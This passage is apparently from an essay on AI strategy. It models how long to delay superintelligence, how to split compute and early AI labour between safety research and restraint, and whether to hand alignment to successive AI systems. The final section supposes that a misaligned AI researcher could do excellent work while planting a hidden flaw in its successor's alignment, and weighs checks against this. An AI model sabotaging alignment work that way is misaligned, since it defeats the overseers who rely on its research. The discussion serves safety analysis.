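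Bostrom left the interests of future generations to later work, but his earlier research had shown that even very long delays can be best for them if the delays lower existential risk. His model gives a sense of how long if it counts the probability that civilisation survives until the launch and that the launch then succeeds, instead of years of life. With Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% a year, this probability is e^(−0.001*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)). The table compares the wait that maximises it with the wait that Bostrom's basic model gives for people now alive.

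| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% of its value | None | 79 years |
| 50% | 1% of its value | None | 170 years |
| 20% | 10% of its value | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% of its value | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 50% of its value | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 50% of its value | 3.9 years | 8 years |
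| 50% | 90% of its value | 1.7 years | 3 years |

When safety research is slow, the best choice for people who want to live for centuries is to launch superintelligence at once, while the best choice for civilisation is to wait for generations. When the risk falls by half or more each year, the best waiting times from the two points of view differ by less than five years. Faster alignment research therefore also makes the moral disagreement between them less important.

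The waits for civilisation depend on restraint holding for as long as anyone wants it to, which is doubtful over 170 years. If it broke down earlier, people would still keep the safety progress they had already made. Waiting would leave them worse off only if the breakdown itself made things worse, for example by letting a more reckless developer build superintelligence first.

### Time without research

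Delay brings these benefits only if somebody uses it to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. If the laboratory stops developing stronger models and gives all its computing power to customers, it learns nothing about safety, and its existing models still pose a risk every month.

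In Gan's main scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Using judgements from the AI Futures Project, he puts the risk of losing control during those months at 75%. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk and to delay development by no more than a year, so development must finish within 30 months. Without safety research, the final system would exceed the cap about 57-fold, so research has to halve its risk nearly six times. That takes about 17 months even with all the laboratory's computing power. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

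He proposes doing the safety research first. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety for some months and then develops its models at the original pace. This is a smaller sacrifice than it might seem, because computing power in the scenario quadruples every year. A laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the rest for more safety research. One version of this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, even if research is only just productive enough for the policy to keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these numbers mostly illustrate how much the outcome depends on it.

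### Dividing early AI's labour

Early AI can help in two ways. It can lengthen the delay, for example by inspecting data centres or helping to negotiate a treaty, and it can speed up alignment research. Total progress is roughly the speed of research multiplied by the time available. A simple example shows what this implies. It assumes that:

- without early AI, restraint lasts 2 years and research lowers the risk at a continuous rate of 0.1 a year;
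- all of early AI's labour together could either add 6 years to the delay or add 0.4 to the rate of research, and any share of the labour produces the same share of the gain;
- the risk of misalignment starts at 50% and ends at 50% × e^(−rate × years);
- early AI is trustworthy enough for both jobs.

| Share of labour spent on lengthening the delay | Years available | Rate of research | Remaining risk |
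|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 18% |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Half | 5 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 0.2 | 14% |
| All | 8 | 0.1 | 22% |

The best share is about 46%. Compared with giving everything to research, an even split lowers the risk by about 7 percentage points and takes three more years. At Carlsmith's rates, civilisation would lose about 0.3 points over those years and the average living person a little over 2, so the delay is worth it from either point of view.

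In this example, all of early AI's labour should go to research if it could add less than 1.6 years to the delay, or if restraint would last ten years without its help. But the example assumes that the last hour of labour on a treaty is as useful as the first. More realistically, a few good AI inspectors would make a large difference and the ten-thousandth very little. If restraint would last ten years anyway, and early AI's contribution to the delay grows with the square root of its share of the labour, then about 9% of the labour should go to lengthening the delay. As long as the first efforts at each task achieve much more than later ones, both tasks should get some of the labour.

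More AI labour should probably go to alignment research than to restraint, because restraint is largely a political problem and extra AI labour may help less with that than with technical work. But governments need an inspection system before the race ends, whereas alignment research may go faster later, when better AI is available to do it. A government might therefore use a large share of its early AI on verification for the first year and move most of it to research afterwards.

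### What people could do with the time

Human researchers could keep working as they do now. This requires the least trust in AI, but Carlsmith thinks they are so few and slow that a hard version of the problem would take them a very long time. Automated alignment research would be much faster, but it limits how strict a halt can be, because the rules would have to let researchers run capable models and use a lot of computing power.

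Human enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour, would bring its benefits later. It might not lower the risk of misalignment at all during the first decade, so it would fail Carlsmith's test in each of those years. The test makes more sense applied to the whole project. At his assumed rate, civilisation would lose about 1 percentage point by waiting ten years, and enhancement would be worth that if it eventually lowered the risk by more.

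Enhanced people might seek power for some of the same reasons that AIs might. Carlsmith also expects they would eventually have to study real AI systems, which would bring back the problem of doing that research safely. Copying human brains onto computers would probably require slow biological experiments, even with AI's help. Partial success at copying brains might still be useful if it taught researchers to build AI that thinks more like a person.

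A delay could also improve the institutions that will make the decisions. Governments could strengthen the restraint, get better at judging evidence and prepare for other effects of advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such gains would help with many problems, because leaders who reason better are less likely to mishandle any problem they face. They might also be more willing to act on evidence that a system is unsafe. Better institutions alone don't align a superintelligence, but they increase the chance that people will do the research and use its results.

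### Handing the problem to AI

Some people hope that early AI could take over the alignment problem entirely. Someone would still have to solve the problem, as C2 requires, but not necessarily humans. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on it. On this plan, people align AIs that can do research at about human level, those AIs align somewhat more capable successors, and so on up to superintelligence. People then have to align only the weakest system in the chain, which is probably much easier.

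The obvious reply is that people would have to trust those AI researchers. A misaligned one could do excellent work for months and leave a flaw in the method for aligning its successor. People could test it on problems they had already solved, or ask several independent systems to look for deliberate errors in each other's work. These checks are useful for research that people can verify, but less useful for judging whether a method will still work on an AI far more capable than any that exists, because there may be no safe way to test that.

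Small doubts also add up. If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of aligning the next correctly, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 60%. If people caught and corrected half of the failures in time, the chance would rise to about 78%. This is a reason to want delay even when AI does all the research, because the AI researchers might finish a generation's work in weeks while people need months to check it.

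How much people need to trust an AI also depends on its job. Human inspectors may later find a data centre that an AI inspector missed, but there may be no chance to correct a flaw in a superintelligence that an AI researcher overlooked. People might therefore have good reason to use early AI for inspections before they rely on it for the most important alignment research, even if they believe that only alignment can end the danger. Humans would still have to do some alignment research first, to learn how to tell which of these systems they can trust.
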